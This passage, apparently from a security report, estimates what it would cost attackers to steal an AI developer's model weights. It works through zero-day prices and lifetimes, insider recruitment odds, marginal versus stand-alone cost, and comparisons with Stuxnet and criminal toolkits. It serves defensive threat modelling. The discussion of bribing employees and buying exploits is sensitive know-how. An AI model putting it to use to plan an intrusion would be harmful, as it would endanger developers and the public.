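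The minimum rule still applies to the finished total. Suppose the attacker could avoid exploits by recruiting two employees, for $2.2 million plus $300,000 in other expenses. At middle values, breaking into the developer would then cost $2.5 million, even if a careful estimate for the software attack came out higher.

However, that cheaper route may not exist. The $2.2 million assumes forty approaches, but RAND's benchmark for SL3 and above allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. If each of them has an independent one-in-twenty chance of accepting, the chance that at least two would accept is only 26 percent. Even two might not be enough, because the benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. An estimate that includes this route should report both its price and how likely it is to be available.

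### Models of risk instead of price

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation SaferAI, combine probabilities and costs for a different purpose, to estimate how much damage AI misuse could add. They built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. To use invented inputs, if 20 groups each made five attempts a year, succeeded 10 percent of the time and caused $2 million of harm per success, the expected loss would be $20 million a year.

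The researchers decided that attack trees were too detailed for this purpose. A tree for one typical network would not represent the variety of real ones, data on particular network set-ups are sparse, and experts would have to supply too many numbers. The researchers instead divided attacks into broad stages, using MITRE's list of 14 attacker objectives. An attack succeeds only if every included stage does, so they multiplied the stages' probabilities of success.

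They also partly address the problem of steps that fail together, because experts estimate the chance of success at each stage on the assumption that the attacker has completed the one before. In the example of the distracted security team, the first stage would have a probability of 50 percent and the others 100 percent, which gives the correct overall probability of 50 percent. A component estimate could use conditional probabilities too.

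If an attacker can try two independent methods and needs only one to work, the models calculate the chance of success as *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*). If each method works half the time, the attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they can try only one. The minimum rule counts only the cheapest route, so it can miss the value of paying for a backup.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. When the researchers had a language model play the part of experts, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent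 lower. Prices also have no upper limit, so experts might disagree just as widely about component prices.

These models don't include price as a separate input, though it presumably affects the number of attackers and how often they try. For common crimes, the researchers could base those numbers partly on past frequencies. There is no comparable record of weight thefts from hardened developers, so price is more useful there as a clue to who could attempt one. But price doesn't measure the harm. A thief might spend $6 million to steal a model and never use it, or use it to cause far more than $6 million in damage.

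Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could find the particular inputs they disagree on. The figures for AI assistance also date from October 2025, before agents took over AISI's simulated networks.

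## The cost of a first use and the cost of another use

The $6.2 million in the worked estimate is what an attacker starting with nothing would pay. Intelligence services rarely start with nothing, which is why RAND objects to such estimates. RAND says they are common and gives the example of a $500,000 price for buying or developing a way to run code through the Chrome browser. A state with large existing infrastructure pays much less than the full price for one more attack, because it routinely develops and maintains such capabilities and can use them many times. RAND lists this among its reasons for thinking that current assessments may underestimate the threat.

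The objection applies even if every component price is accurate. Even if the exploit costs exactly $500,000, that price may be a poor guide to what the next operation costs someone who already has the exploit.

### Three measures of cost

Suppose a state spends $5 million developing a capability and uses it in 20 operations that each cost $100,000 to run. If it used the capability only once, that operation would cost $5.1 million, which is the stand-alone cost. Over all 20, development costs $250,000 per operation, so the average cost is $350,000.

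The marginal cost is what one more operation costs a state that already has the capability. It excludes the $5 million, which the state has already spent. But with each operation, the state risks losing the capability, because the vendor can fix the flaw if the target notices the operation and works out how it was done. Suppose each use carries a 5 percent risk of that loss and the capability is still worth $3 million. The expected loss is $150,000, and the marginal cost is $250,000.

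In the table, *D* is the development cost, *n* the number of operations, *r* the running cost of one operation, *p* the risk of exposure and *V* the remaining value of the capability.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | *D* + *r* | $5.1 million |
| Average cost | *D*/*n* + *r* | $350,000 |
| Marginal cost | *r* + *pV* | $250,000 |

An estimator should not add the $250,000 share of development to the $150,000 exposure cost, because both charge the operation for using up the same capability. Adding them to the running cost would give $500,000 an operation, or $10 million for all 20, but the state spends only $7 million.

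The two charges are closely related because both depend on the risk of exposure. If each use has a 5 percent chance of destroying a capability, the capability lasts 20 uses on average, and the average cost is spread over those 20 uses. If the capability kept its full value of $5 million until it was exposed, the exposure cost would be $250,000 and the marginal cost would equal the average cost. In the example, the marginal cost is lower because the capability has already lost $2 million of its value.

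The attacker uses each measure for a different decision. By Schechter's test, the state should build the capability only if each operation is worth more than $350,000. Once the state has the capability, an operation only has to be worth more than $250,000. A theft worth $300,000 would not have justified building the capability, but a state that already had it would still carry out the theft.

The gap between the cost of a first use and the cost of another can be much wider. RAND expects that a few states can break the encryption or authentication schemes on which many organisations depend. Developing this capability is very costly, and every use makes detection more likely, but RAND thinks such a state could still easily use it 10,000 times a year. If the capability cost $100 million (an invented figure) and lasted one year, each operation's share of that cost would be $10,000.

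### How long a zero-day lasts

The number of times an exploit can be used depends partly on how long the flaw stays secret. The most direct evidence is in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which draws on records of 207 exploits that a private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, worked on between 2002 and 2016. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states, and states use many of its products, so its stock is a reasonable stand-in for a government's.

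The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average from the time BUSBY found the flaw until someone outside the group discovered it. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. RAND's 2024 report cites a median of five years from the same study, which is lower than the average because a few very long-lived exploits raise the average.

In 21 of the 207 cases, nobody had discovered the flaw, but programmers had removed it from newer versions while revising the code for other reasons. These exploits still worked on older versions but would be useless against a developer that installs every update. Another 13 flaws were in products that their vendors no longer maintained, so they would probably remain exploitable for as long as anyone used those products.

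Exploits that BUSBY bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. An attacker who uses a $500,000 exploit four times a year gets 27 or 28 uses from one that lasts 6.9 years, at about $18,000 each, but only five or six from one that lasts 1.4 years, at about $89,000 each. States that find their own flaws therefore have an advantage over buyers even when they pay the same for each exploit. However, they also have to pay for exploits they never use. One development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits were never used, which would double the development cost of each one that it did use.

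Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery, when someone else independently finds a flaw that the holder is keeping secret. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the stock. The figure was below 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the full 14 years. The annual rate is hard to reconcile with the average life of 6.9 years, which would mean that outsiders found 13 or 14 percent of the flaws a year if the chance of discovery were the same every year. However, the 5.76 percent is a median, and the rate varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

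*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more frequent rediscovery in a different set of flaws. The overall rate was 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. These figures are corrected, because *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported two mistakes in the first version. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among disclosed flaws, whereas Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that BUSBY was trying to keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who want to exploit flaws privately may look for different kinds, and use different methods, than people who intend to report them.

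Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* compares a state's stock of exploits to a supermarket's stock of food, where bread needs replacing much sooner than salted herring. A state would like to know in advance which exploits will last, but Ablon and Bogart found nothing that would let it predict this. The Intercept (2017) reported that flaws did not have shorter lifespans if they were more severe or were in more widely available programs. Their sample may have been too small to show such differences.

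Another RAND study is more relevant to the software on an AI developer's servers. It found that flaws in enterprise IT infrastructure had lasted 1,115 days on average, longer than those in other categories of software. The researchers took this as a sign that exploits for such software cost less to develop. The long lifetime should also make them cheaper per use, since a state has about three years to reuse them.

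### Whether AI shortens these lives

BUSBY's records end in March 2016, long before AI agents could search for flaws on their own. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, counted 89,749 publicly disclosed flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. These old flaws are the most relevant here because a state could have been relying on them for years.

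Neither number measures how many privately held exploits have died. Few records include the tool that found the flaw, and outside the Linux kernel only 2 to 3 percent include the flaw's age. The next table shows what would happen to a private stock of exploits if rediscovery rose as much as public disclosure has. The middle column starts from Ablon and Bogart's annual rate of 5.76 percent, and the right-hand column starts from the higher rate implied by their figure for the average life of an exploit.

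| Increase in the rate of discovery | Share still secret after three years, at the lower starting rate | At the higher starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 65% |
| 2.3 times, like all disclosures | 66% | 37% |
| 6 times, like old and severe flaws at the low end | 34% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that AI agents find the same flaws that states keep, which nobody has tested, though there is some reason to think they might. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026, and that attempts to exploit it began before the agreed date for publishing the details. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with a language model as already public.

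An exploit also keeps working until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix, and this process has not become faster. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Of the reports that AI companies and others sent in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26 percent had led to a fix. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, likewise argue that when flaws are cheap to find, the shortage becomes one of people to review and release fixes. The working lives of exploits have probably become shorter, but by less than the rise in disclosures suggests.

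Shorter lives would raise the average cost of using an exploit but could lower the marginal cost. If the capability in the example served eight operations instead of 20, its average cost would rise from $350,000 to $725,000. But the state would also have less to lose by using a capability that will soon expire. If its remaining value fell from $3 million to $1 million, the marginal cost would drop from $250,000 to $150,000. Faster discovery therefore makes a stock of exploits more expensive to maintain and gives its owner less reason to save them for the most important targets. Cheaper discovery also reduces the cost of exposure, because a state that can replace a lost exploit for $500,000 loses little more than that when someone finds it.

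### A few zero-days and many

The example has one capability, but states may hold many. RAND treats "direct access to zero-days at scale" as a separate kind of attack from finding or buying individual ones, and says that defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50. Monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop the first attacker, but the second may have a zero-day for the monitoring software and another for each layer, with spares for any that fail.

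This appears to conflict with Ablon and Bogart's suggestion that a few exploits in reserve may be enough, since exploits last so long and outsiders rarely find them. But Ablon and Bogart were considering how to replace an exploit that stops working, whereas RAND is concerned about an attacker who can use many at once against one target.

A state can acquire zero-days in bulk without buying them. RAND describes a Chinese law that requires researchers to disclose zero-days to the state before telling the affected product's maker. RAND concludes that the Chinese government probably has access to most zero-days reported from China before a fix exists, and cites reports that the state uses them in attacks. A state can also steal zero-days from another state. Chinese groups have obtained US National Security Agency exploits several times, and used one of them, EpMe, at least four years before its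 public discovery.

The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies know about or keep them for use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws are rarely rediscovered and last a long time, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. An agency's stock of flaws can therefore grow over the years even if it finds only a few at a time.

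No component price fits this kind of access. Fifty exploits at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, but a state that receives the reports by law pays mainly for the officials who process them. A private group might not be able to buy the same collection for $25 million, because brokers may not have 50 exploits for the products one developer uses.

Reported flaws don't last as long as secret ones, because the vendor learns about them too. Suppose a state receives 200 useful reports a year (an invented number) and vendors take about 100 days to fix each flaw. The state will have about 55 unfixed flaws at any time, though the set will keep changing. It also needs time to turn each report into a working exploit. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to do this after finding a flaw, which would leave the state about 78 days to use each exploit.

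A state with such a supply loses very little when an exploit is exposed. If the exploit would have stopped working within three months anyway and another will soon replace it, *V* is close to zero and the marginal cost is little more than the running cost. A stand-alone estimate overstates the cost most in this case.

### When reuse saves less

RAND's objection applies less to a hardened developer, partly because the developer's own defences can raise the exposure cost. If better detection raises the risk of exposure in the example from 5 to 40 percent, the marginal cost rises from $250,000 to $1.3 million. A state might then keep its best exploits for targets that watch their networks less carefully. Detection raises the exposure cost only if the defender learns which flaw the attacker used. Disconnecting a machine after an alarm may end the operation but leave the exploit secret.

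How often states lose capabilities this way is unclear. RAND says that most of the advanced groups, which include state teams, persist for years before anyone discovers them. This suggests a low risk per operation, but it describes targets in general, few of which would meet RAND's standards for a hardened developer.

An exploit can also keep some of its value after exposure. Vendors fix flaws quickly once they know of attacks. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), an analysis of 937 zero-days, gives a median "zero-day window" of 9 days and a mean of 34.2. In one of the databases it uses, vendors had fixed 71.3 percent of the flaws the same day. Many users are slower to install fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025. An exposed exploit would be useless against a developer that updates promptly, but the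 state could keep using it against slower targets.

Some tools can't be reused against another target. According to RAND, the most highly resourced state operations have teams that can tailor their research to each target. Suppose that $2 million of the $5 million in the example went on tools for one developer's internal software. Only the other $3 million can be shared among 20 operations, so the average cost of the operation against this developer is $2.25 million. For a state that already has the shared part but not the special tools, the marginal cost is at least $2.1 million. The state could spread the cost of the special tools by stealing from the same developer again. If they also worked for the next three models, they would cost $500,000 per theft.

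The same limit applies to the other components. In the worked estimate of $6.2 million, exploits account for $2 million. An attacker who already has them, and faces a 5 percent risk of losing them, would still pay $4.3 million, a saving of about 30 percent. The saving in the simpler example was 95 percent because nearly all of the cost was for reusable components. If the state also treats its staff as already paid for, the $6.2 million falls to $1.3 million, most of it for recruiting a human source. The lower figure excludes the value of the other work the staff would have done during the year.

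### Which measure fits which attacker

Stand-alone cost still applies to attackers with no existing stock, such as a new criminal group or a state that is only starting a cyber programme. Even they may pay less than the full purchase price. Ablon and Bogart found that some sellers lease exploits, usually to one customer at a time for about two years. Companies that sell access to many customers reduce the cost further. RAND notes that an iPhone exploit from NSO Group served all its clients for years. A new attacker who becomes an NSO client pays something closer to NSO's average cost plus its profit.

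| Attacker | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New criminal group or state programme planning one operation | Stand-alone cost | It has to obtain everything and may never use it again |
| State or spyware company deciding whether to build a capability | Average cost | It can spread the expense over many operations or customers |
| State that already has suitable tools | Marginal cost | It has already paid for development and now risks only exposure |
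| State that needs special tools for this developer | Marginal cost, including the full price of the new tools | Other operations cannot share that expense |
| State with bulk access to zero-days | Marginal cost, with almost nothing for exposure | It can replace a lost exploit at little expense |

An attacker can move down the table over time. A criminal group that keeps its tools after a first success pays only the marginal cost of its second operation, so the stand-alone figure no longer applies to it once it has become more dangerous.

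For an established state, a stand-alone estimate is an upper limit on the marginal cost of an intrusion, because the state could always ignore what it owns and buy everything again. Estimating the marginal cost itself requires knowing the risk of exposure and the value of the tools that exposure would destroy. A developer can influence the risk and test its own detection, but the tools' value depends on the state's other targets and on how many spare exploits it has, which it keeps secret.

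## Checks against operations and programmes whose cost is known

The worked total of $6.2 million is for an invented operation, so there are no accounts to check it against. An estimator can still test the method on operations and programmes that other people have priced and see whether the figures are of a similar size. The available cases are imperfect tests because none involves a stolen model, several of the prices are second-hand, and the most famous operation was an act of sabotage.

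### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malicious software that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) repeats an estimate that it cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" and took two or three years to develop. SecurityWeek reported a higher figure from the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. One of the newspaper's sources said that Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had put the development cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. The malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted that amount. According to a reader's comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*, Raiu's own figures were $20 million for the software and $1 billion for the whole operation.

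None of these figures comes from a published budget, and a reader's comment is poor evidence. Raiu's two figures are still useful, if the reader reported them correctly, because they separate the cost of the software from all other costs. The software would be 2 percent of the total, so an estimate that covered only the code would be too low by a factor of 50.

Counting only the programmers would give an even lower figure. The security company Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people developed Stuxnet over about six months. At $300,000 per person a year, the higher of the two rates assumed earlier for operators, that team would have cost between $750,000 and $1.5 million. Symantec's count left out managers, testers and the people who built systems to imitate the target.

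*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) compares the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides. Slayton's policy brief on the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. Intelligence was the main expense, because the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside the centrifuges to sabotage them. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies on the ground to get it. Slayton also found that skilled labour, not technology, accounted for most of the cost on both sides.

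The largest part of any component estimate of Stuxnet is the cost of the spying, which has no market price, so most of the total depends on the estimator's judgement.

Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quoted an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like equipment failure. On Raiu's figure of $20 million for the software, that would be more than $10 million. A thief who copies model weights has less to disguise, since the files still work afterwards, but has to stay hidden at least until the copy is complete.

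Natanz was in some ways harder to reach than an AI developer would be. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano, 2017) describes it as "a hardened, unnetworked, isolated target", whereas a commercial developer's models have to be online. The attackers' goal was also harder to achieve. Slayton argues that breaking into an information system can be relatively cheap, and that costs rise steeply when the attacker wants a particular physical effect. Copying weights is closer to the cheaper kind of operation, so the billion-dollar figure is probably much too high for it. An attacker might still have to pay for unwritten knowledge, such as who at the developer can approve a transfer and what the security team considers normal.

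Valeriano also thinks Stuxnet was probably an outlier and a poor test of a general theory. He and Slayton disagree about whether anyone can measure an operation's chance of success, the input that affected the worked estimate more than any price. She doubts that precise data will appear. He replies that the numbers could come from the many breaches that become public and from the war games and exercises that governments run on simulated networks. His argument works better for common attacks than for rare ones. An exercise can show how often an attack works against a simulated network, but somebody still has to judge how closely that network resembles the real target.

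### A budget for a national hacking force

In *Kim Jong-il and me*, Miller (2010) estimated the cost of a whole organisation. Charlie Miller, a security consultant who had previously worked for the NSA for five years, imagined that North Korea had hired him to build a force that could attack the United States. His talk gave the number of people in each job and their salaries. He put the pay of the force's 592 people at $45.9 million a year and their equipment at $3 million, a total of about $49 million. The salaries for the separate jobs add up to $45.4 million, and the table uses that figure.

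| Work | People | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | 90 | $10.2 million |
| Building and maintaining a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | 280 | $17.1 million |
| Breaking into well-defended targets | 60 | $5.4 million |
| Writing and testing other tools | 55 | $3.7 million |
| Agents abroad, technical consultants and system administrators | 50 | $2.9 million |
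| Management | 57 | $6.2 million |

Much of this force would not help to steal weights. The botnet was for flooding networks with traffic, and its staff are almost half of the total. Without them, the remaining pay and all of the equipment cost $31.4 million a year. If the 60 operators worked in teams of ten, like the team in the worked estimate, each team would account for $5.2 million a year. Miller did not price a human source, and without one the worked estimate comes to $5.1 million.

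The two estimates are close partly by luck. The team size is an assumption, and a team of five would change the figure to $2.6 million, while a team of 20 would change it to $10.5 million. Miller also used American salaries from 2010. The breakdown gives better support than the total because it depends less on team size. Excluding the botnet staff, exploit staff account for 36 percent of Miller's pay total, and exploits make up 32 percent of the worked estimate. Excluding both the exploit and botnet staff, Miller has 2.7 other people for every operator, while the worked estimate assumes two. Excluding the botnet's managers as well would lower Miller's ratio to a little over two.

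The plan also implies a price for exploits that an attacker develops in-house. The 90 exploit staff would cost $5.1 million in the first six months, by which time Miller expected them to have found a couple of usable zero-days. That is about $2.5 million each, similar to what the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024 for a chain of exploits against the Chrome browser. He expected the same staff to have zero-days for every combination of browser and operating system after 18 months, so the average cost would drop sharply. They would also be writing exploits for known flaws, so only part of their cost should be attributed to the zero-days.

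His budget omits buildings, travel, employee benefits, intelligence analysts and spies. It counts ten experienced agents abroad as free because another agency would pay them, and some servers as free because the force would use computers it had already hijacked. He was open about these omissions. A state might well have such resources already, but an attacker who starts with nothing would have to buy them.

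The weakest assumption is that the plan would work. Miller predicted a foothold in the hard targets within nine months and control of all of them within two years, and he did not budget for failure. His hard targets were large corporations, banks, air traffic control and the US military's unclassified network. Their separate security zones and dedicated security teams probably made them closer to a hardened developer than most companies of the time were. But he was not considering an AI company's safeguards, and he thought the size of existing botnets suggested that no target was really hard.

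### Toolkits at criminal prices

For *Hack at all cost* (2019), analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies studied 29 groups that run long, planned intrusions. They priced the groups' tools, looking for the same or similar ones on 190 criminal sites. The totals vary widely.

| Toolkit | Estimated cost | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set | $15,000 | $2,000 for making malicious attachments, up to $5,000 for malware, at least $8,000 for commercial security-testing software |
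| Silence, a group that robs banks | $55,000 | A $2,500 monthly subscription, plus tools the group wrote itself |
| Silence's 2018 theft from PIR Bank in Russia | $66,000 | Similar, with commercial security-testing software |
| APT38, a group that steals money with methods typical of spies | More than $500,000 | 26 custom families of malware |

The first total appears in IT World Canada's *Cost of mounting an APT attack could be as low as US$15,000*, whose headline used the lowest figure available. The last total, for APT38, is a lower bound because the analysts priced software that nobody sells using the cheapest advertisement they could find for custom malware. They mention elsewhere that criminals pay $20,000 or more for a custom tool, and 26 tools at $20,000 each would cost $520,000. The APT38 estimate therefore appears to be a single low price multiplied by the number of tools.

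Tool prices can leave out much of an operation's cost, as the PIR Bank theft shows. The thieves took $930,000, and Positive Technologies estimates that they paid 15 to 50 percent of it, or $140,000 to $465,000, to the people who withdrew and laundered the cash. The tools would then be only 12 to 32 percent of the combined cost of tools and laundering, excluding the thieves' own time. Stolen model weights don't need laundering, but using them requires computers that can run the model, which a list of intrusion tools would also leave out.

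The estimate for APT38 also omits labour. The group stays in a victim's network for an average of 155 days. Ten people working for that long would cost about $130,000 at $30,000 a year each, or $1.3 million at $300,000. At the higher rate, their pay would be more than twice the minimum cost of the tools.

Positive Technologies' basic toolkit includes no zero-days, which would add to the cost. The company found one for a common document reader on sale for $130,000 and noted that others can cost over $1 million. However, a group can reuse its tools and so spread their cost over several thefts. The company acknowledged that its amounts were approximate and that real expenses could be much higher.

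The firm sells security products, and low prices for attacks help persuade customers that they need protection. The United States has since sanctioned the firm. Both facts are reasons to want other evidence, particularly for the lowest totals, though neither shows that the prices are wrong. The targets were also very different from a hardened developer. They were mostly banks, and the attackers usually began by deceiving an employee with an email.

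### Prices for a finished job

A price for a finished job covers steps that an estimate from component prices might miss, because the seller has already paid for all of them. It also includes the seller's profit and, on average, the cost of failed attempts, though the buyer may still have some work to do.

The $900,000 that Azimuth received for getting into one iPhone is the simplest example. The investigators already had the phone, and its owner could not respond to an alarm, so a remote attack on a monitored network should cost more. Azimuth may also have charged less than its full development cost if it expected to reuse the method.

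Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero are closer to the theft of a model. The broker paid him about $1.3 million for eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant. Trenchant's main assets were digital secrets, and as a supplier to the US government it presumably had stricter security than an ordinary company. But Williams was its general manager, so the price is what one senior insider accepted for components he could already access. It might have been far higher if he had needed help to get past other people's controls.

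The group behind the failed plot against Tesla expected to spend $1.5 million in total. At the middle prices in the worked estimate, recruiting one employee and covering $300,000 in other expenses would cost $1.4 million. The totals are similar, but the group planned to spend most of its money on the bribe, while in the estimate the bribe is only $100,000 and most of the money goes to approaches that fail.

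Spyware contracts, such as Mexico's with NSO Group, are harder to use as checks. Positive Technologies puts the price of FinSpy, a commercial system for watching people through their own computers, at $1.6 million. Customers can use it against many people, so this price is not the cost of one intrusion. The licence also did not cover the zero-days that some buyers needed to install it. Such systems are made for spying on individuals and would not by themselves get anyone into the servers that hold a developer's weights.

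### Dividing a budget by a count

A third approach starts with government spending. Miller compared his imaginary force with annual budgets of $56 million for North Korea's cyber warfare, $76 million for Iran's and $105 million for US Cyber Command, the military's main organisation for operations on computer networks. NextGov's *Air Force and Army Disclose Budget For Hacking Operations* (2013) reported that the Pentagon had for the first time detailed $30 million in spending on Air Force cyberattack operations.

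His total of $49 million is within a factor of about two of each of these. That is a fairly good result for an estimate built from salaries, but it is not an independent test, because he already had three of the figures when he presented his own. The figures for North Korea and Iran are presumably outsiders' guesses, since neither country publishes such a budget. Cyber Command also defends military networks, which his force would not do.

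Estimating the cost of one operation from a budget is harder. US documents made public in 2013 recorded 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Dividing Cyber Command's $105 million by that number gives about $455,000 per operation, but there are several reasons not to trust this figure.

The budget does not match the count of operations, because the $105 million covers only one military command in 2010, while intelligence agencies also run operations with their own money. If Stuxnet cost $1 billion, it would have taken more than nine years of Cyber Command's budget, so other organisations must have paid for most of it. The true average could be several times higher than $455,000.

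Even a matching budget and count would give only an average, and individual operations can cost far more or less. If 230 operations cost $100,000 each and the 231st cost $82 million, the total would still be $105 million and the average still $455,000, though no operation cost close to that. An attack on a hardened developer would probably be among the expensive ones, so the average is a poor guide to its cost.

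The result also depends on what counts as an operation. An agency might count a two-year campaign against one ministry as a single operation, or count each new intrusion separately. Some of the money pays for tools and training that later operations will use, and some operations use tools bought with earlier budgets, so the result is neither the cost of mounting one operation from scratch nor the cost of adding one more. Waste can also raise the result. NextGov reported that some analysts suspected the armed services of duplicating one another's hacking investments.

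### Where the figures agree

The last column of the table compares each figure with the worked estimate of $6.2 million.

| Evidence | Case | Cost | Target | Compared with $6.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component estimate | Positive Technologies: PIR Bank toolkit | $66,000 | Commercial bank | 94 times lower |
| Component estimate | Positive Technologies: APT38 toolkit | Over $500,000 | Banks | Up to 12 times lower |
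| Component estimate | Miller: one team of ten operators for a year | $5.2 million | Large companies and government networks in 2010 | About the same |
| Expert's estimate | Stuxnet software | $20 million | Isolated nuclear plant | 3 times higher |
| Expert's estimate | Whole Stuxnet operation | $1 billion | Isolated nuclear plant | 160 times higher |
| Attacker's budget | Tesla plot | $1.5 million | Large manufacturer, through an employee | 4 times lower |
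| Price of a result | Azimuth | $900,000 | One phone in the customer's possession | 7 times lower |
| Price of a result | Williams's components | $1.3 million received | Defence contractor, through its own manager | 5 times lower |
| Budget divided by count | US operations | $455,000 | Unknown mixture | 14 times lower |

Five of the nine figures are within a factor of ten of the worked estimate: the team of ten operators, the Stuxnet software, the Tesla plot and the two prices for results. The figures for the APT38 toolkit and the average US operation are just outside that range. The toolkit figure would probably fall within it if wages were included, and the US average probably would if the budgets of intelligence agencies were included.

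Two figures are furthest from the estimate because of what they cover. The bank toolkit figure excludes staff and zero-days, while the Stuxnet figure includes years of spying and physical sabotage, which someone stealing model weights would not need on the same scale. An estimator working from component prices could go wrong in either direction, by pricing the tools and forgetting the staff or by using the most famous operation as a guide to an ordinary one.

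The agreement among the other figures is weaker than it looks. A factor of ten in either direction allows anything from $620,000 to $62 million, so an estimate could pass this test and still be wrong by enough to change which attackers could afford the operation. The figures also measure different things, and errors may cancel out. For instance, the price of Williams's components is low because he already had access, while the estimate for the Stuxnet software is high partly because of the disguise. The $20 million is an outsider's estimate. Only the Azimuth and Williams figures are sums that someone is known to have paid, and neither sum was for a remote intrusion into a defended network.

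The comparison makes some totals hard to believe. Anyone who estimated the cost of a theft from a hardened developer at $50,000 would have to explain why it was so much cheaper than getting into one phone. A total of $1 billion would be plausible only if the operation included an expense comparable to the intelligence work for Stuxnet.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The best test would be a theft of weights from an AI developer, with a record of what the thief spent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. (A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights.)

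This could mean that such thefts cost more than attackers are willing to pay. But attackers may also have wanted something else from AI companies, tried and failed without anyone reporting it, or succeeded in secret. A recent theft is especially hard to rule out because, according to RAND, most advanced groups remain undiscovered for years. If thefts took three years on average to be discovered, with an equal chance of discovery each month, a theft at the end of 2024 would have had only about a 28 percent chance of becoming known by the end of 2025.

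Even a confirmed theft might not reveal what the operation cost. Investigators can often recover an intruder's software and trace some of the servers, but they rarely learn what the people involved were paid or how much was spent on failed attempts. The prices in the Williams case became public because prosecutors had his contracts. The first known price for stolen weights may likewise come from the trial of an employee, which would show what the attacker paid that person but could leave the rest of the operation's cost unknown.

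## The budgets of the five tiers set against the estimates

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sets a budget for each tier of attacker. The quickest way to compare these budgets is to count the zero-days each can buy. The top of the price range RAND cited in 2024 was $2.5 million. At that price, an OC3 operation with $1 million cannot buy one, an OC4 operation can buy four with its entire budget, and an OC5 operation can buy 400. The next table repeats the calculation with newer prices. OC1 and OC2 operations cannot afford a zero-day at any of these prices.

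| Price of one exploit or chain | OC3 ($1 million) | OC4 ($10 million) | OC5 ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000: top contest prize for model-serving software, 2026 | 25 | 250 | 25,000 |
| $500,000: average promised to Peter Williams per component | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| $2.5 million: RAND's top price, 2024 | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| $3 million: Crowdfense's top offer for a Chrome chain, 2024 | 0 | 3 | 333 |
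| $9 million: Crowdfense's top offer for a phone chain, 2024 | 0 | 1 | 111 |

OC3's budget covers anywhere from no exploits to 25, depending on what the exploit has to break. If each defensive layer takes one exploit, OC3 can get through the two layers of RAND's SL3 benchmark as long as exploits cost no more than $500,000 each. OC4 can get through four layers at up to $2.5 million per exploit, or eight at up to $1.25 million. These limits assume that the attacker spends money only on exploits.

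The OC5 column is mostly hypothetical, because brokers are unlikely to have that many suitable exploits. An OC5 attacker would hire people to find flaws, and an OC3 group that cannot afford a broker's prices might do the same. Both would be paying for labour, so it matters whether RAND's budgets cover it.

### Whether the budgets cover wages

RAND's definitions leave open whether the budgets cover wages. The next table shows what would be left for exploits, bribes and servers if they do. It counts "several days" as five working days, "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as six months and "years" as three years.

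| Tier | Person-years | Budget per person-year | Left if each person costs $30,000 a year | Left at $100,000 | Left at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0.02 | $50,000 | $400 | Nothing | Nothing |
| OC2 | 0.08 | $125,000 | $7,600 | $2,000 | Nothing |
| OC3 | 5 | $200,000 | $850,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| OC4 | 100 | $100,000 | $7 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| OC5 | 3,000 | $333,000 | $910 million | $700 million | $100 million |

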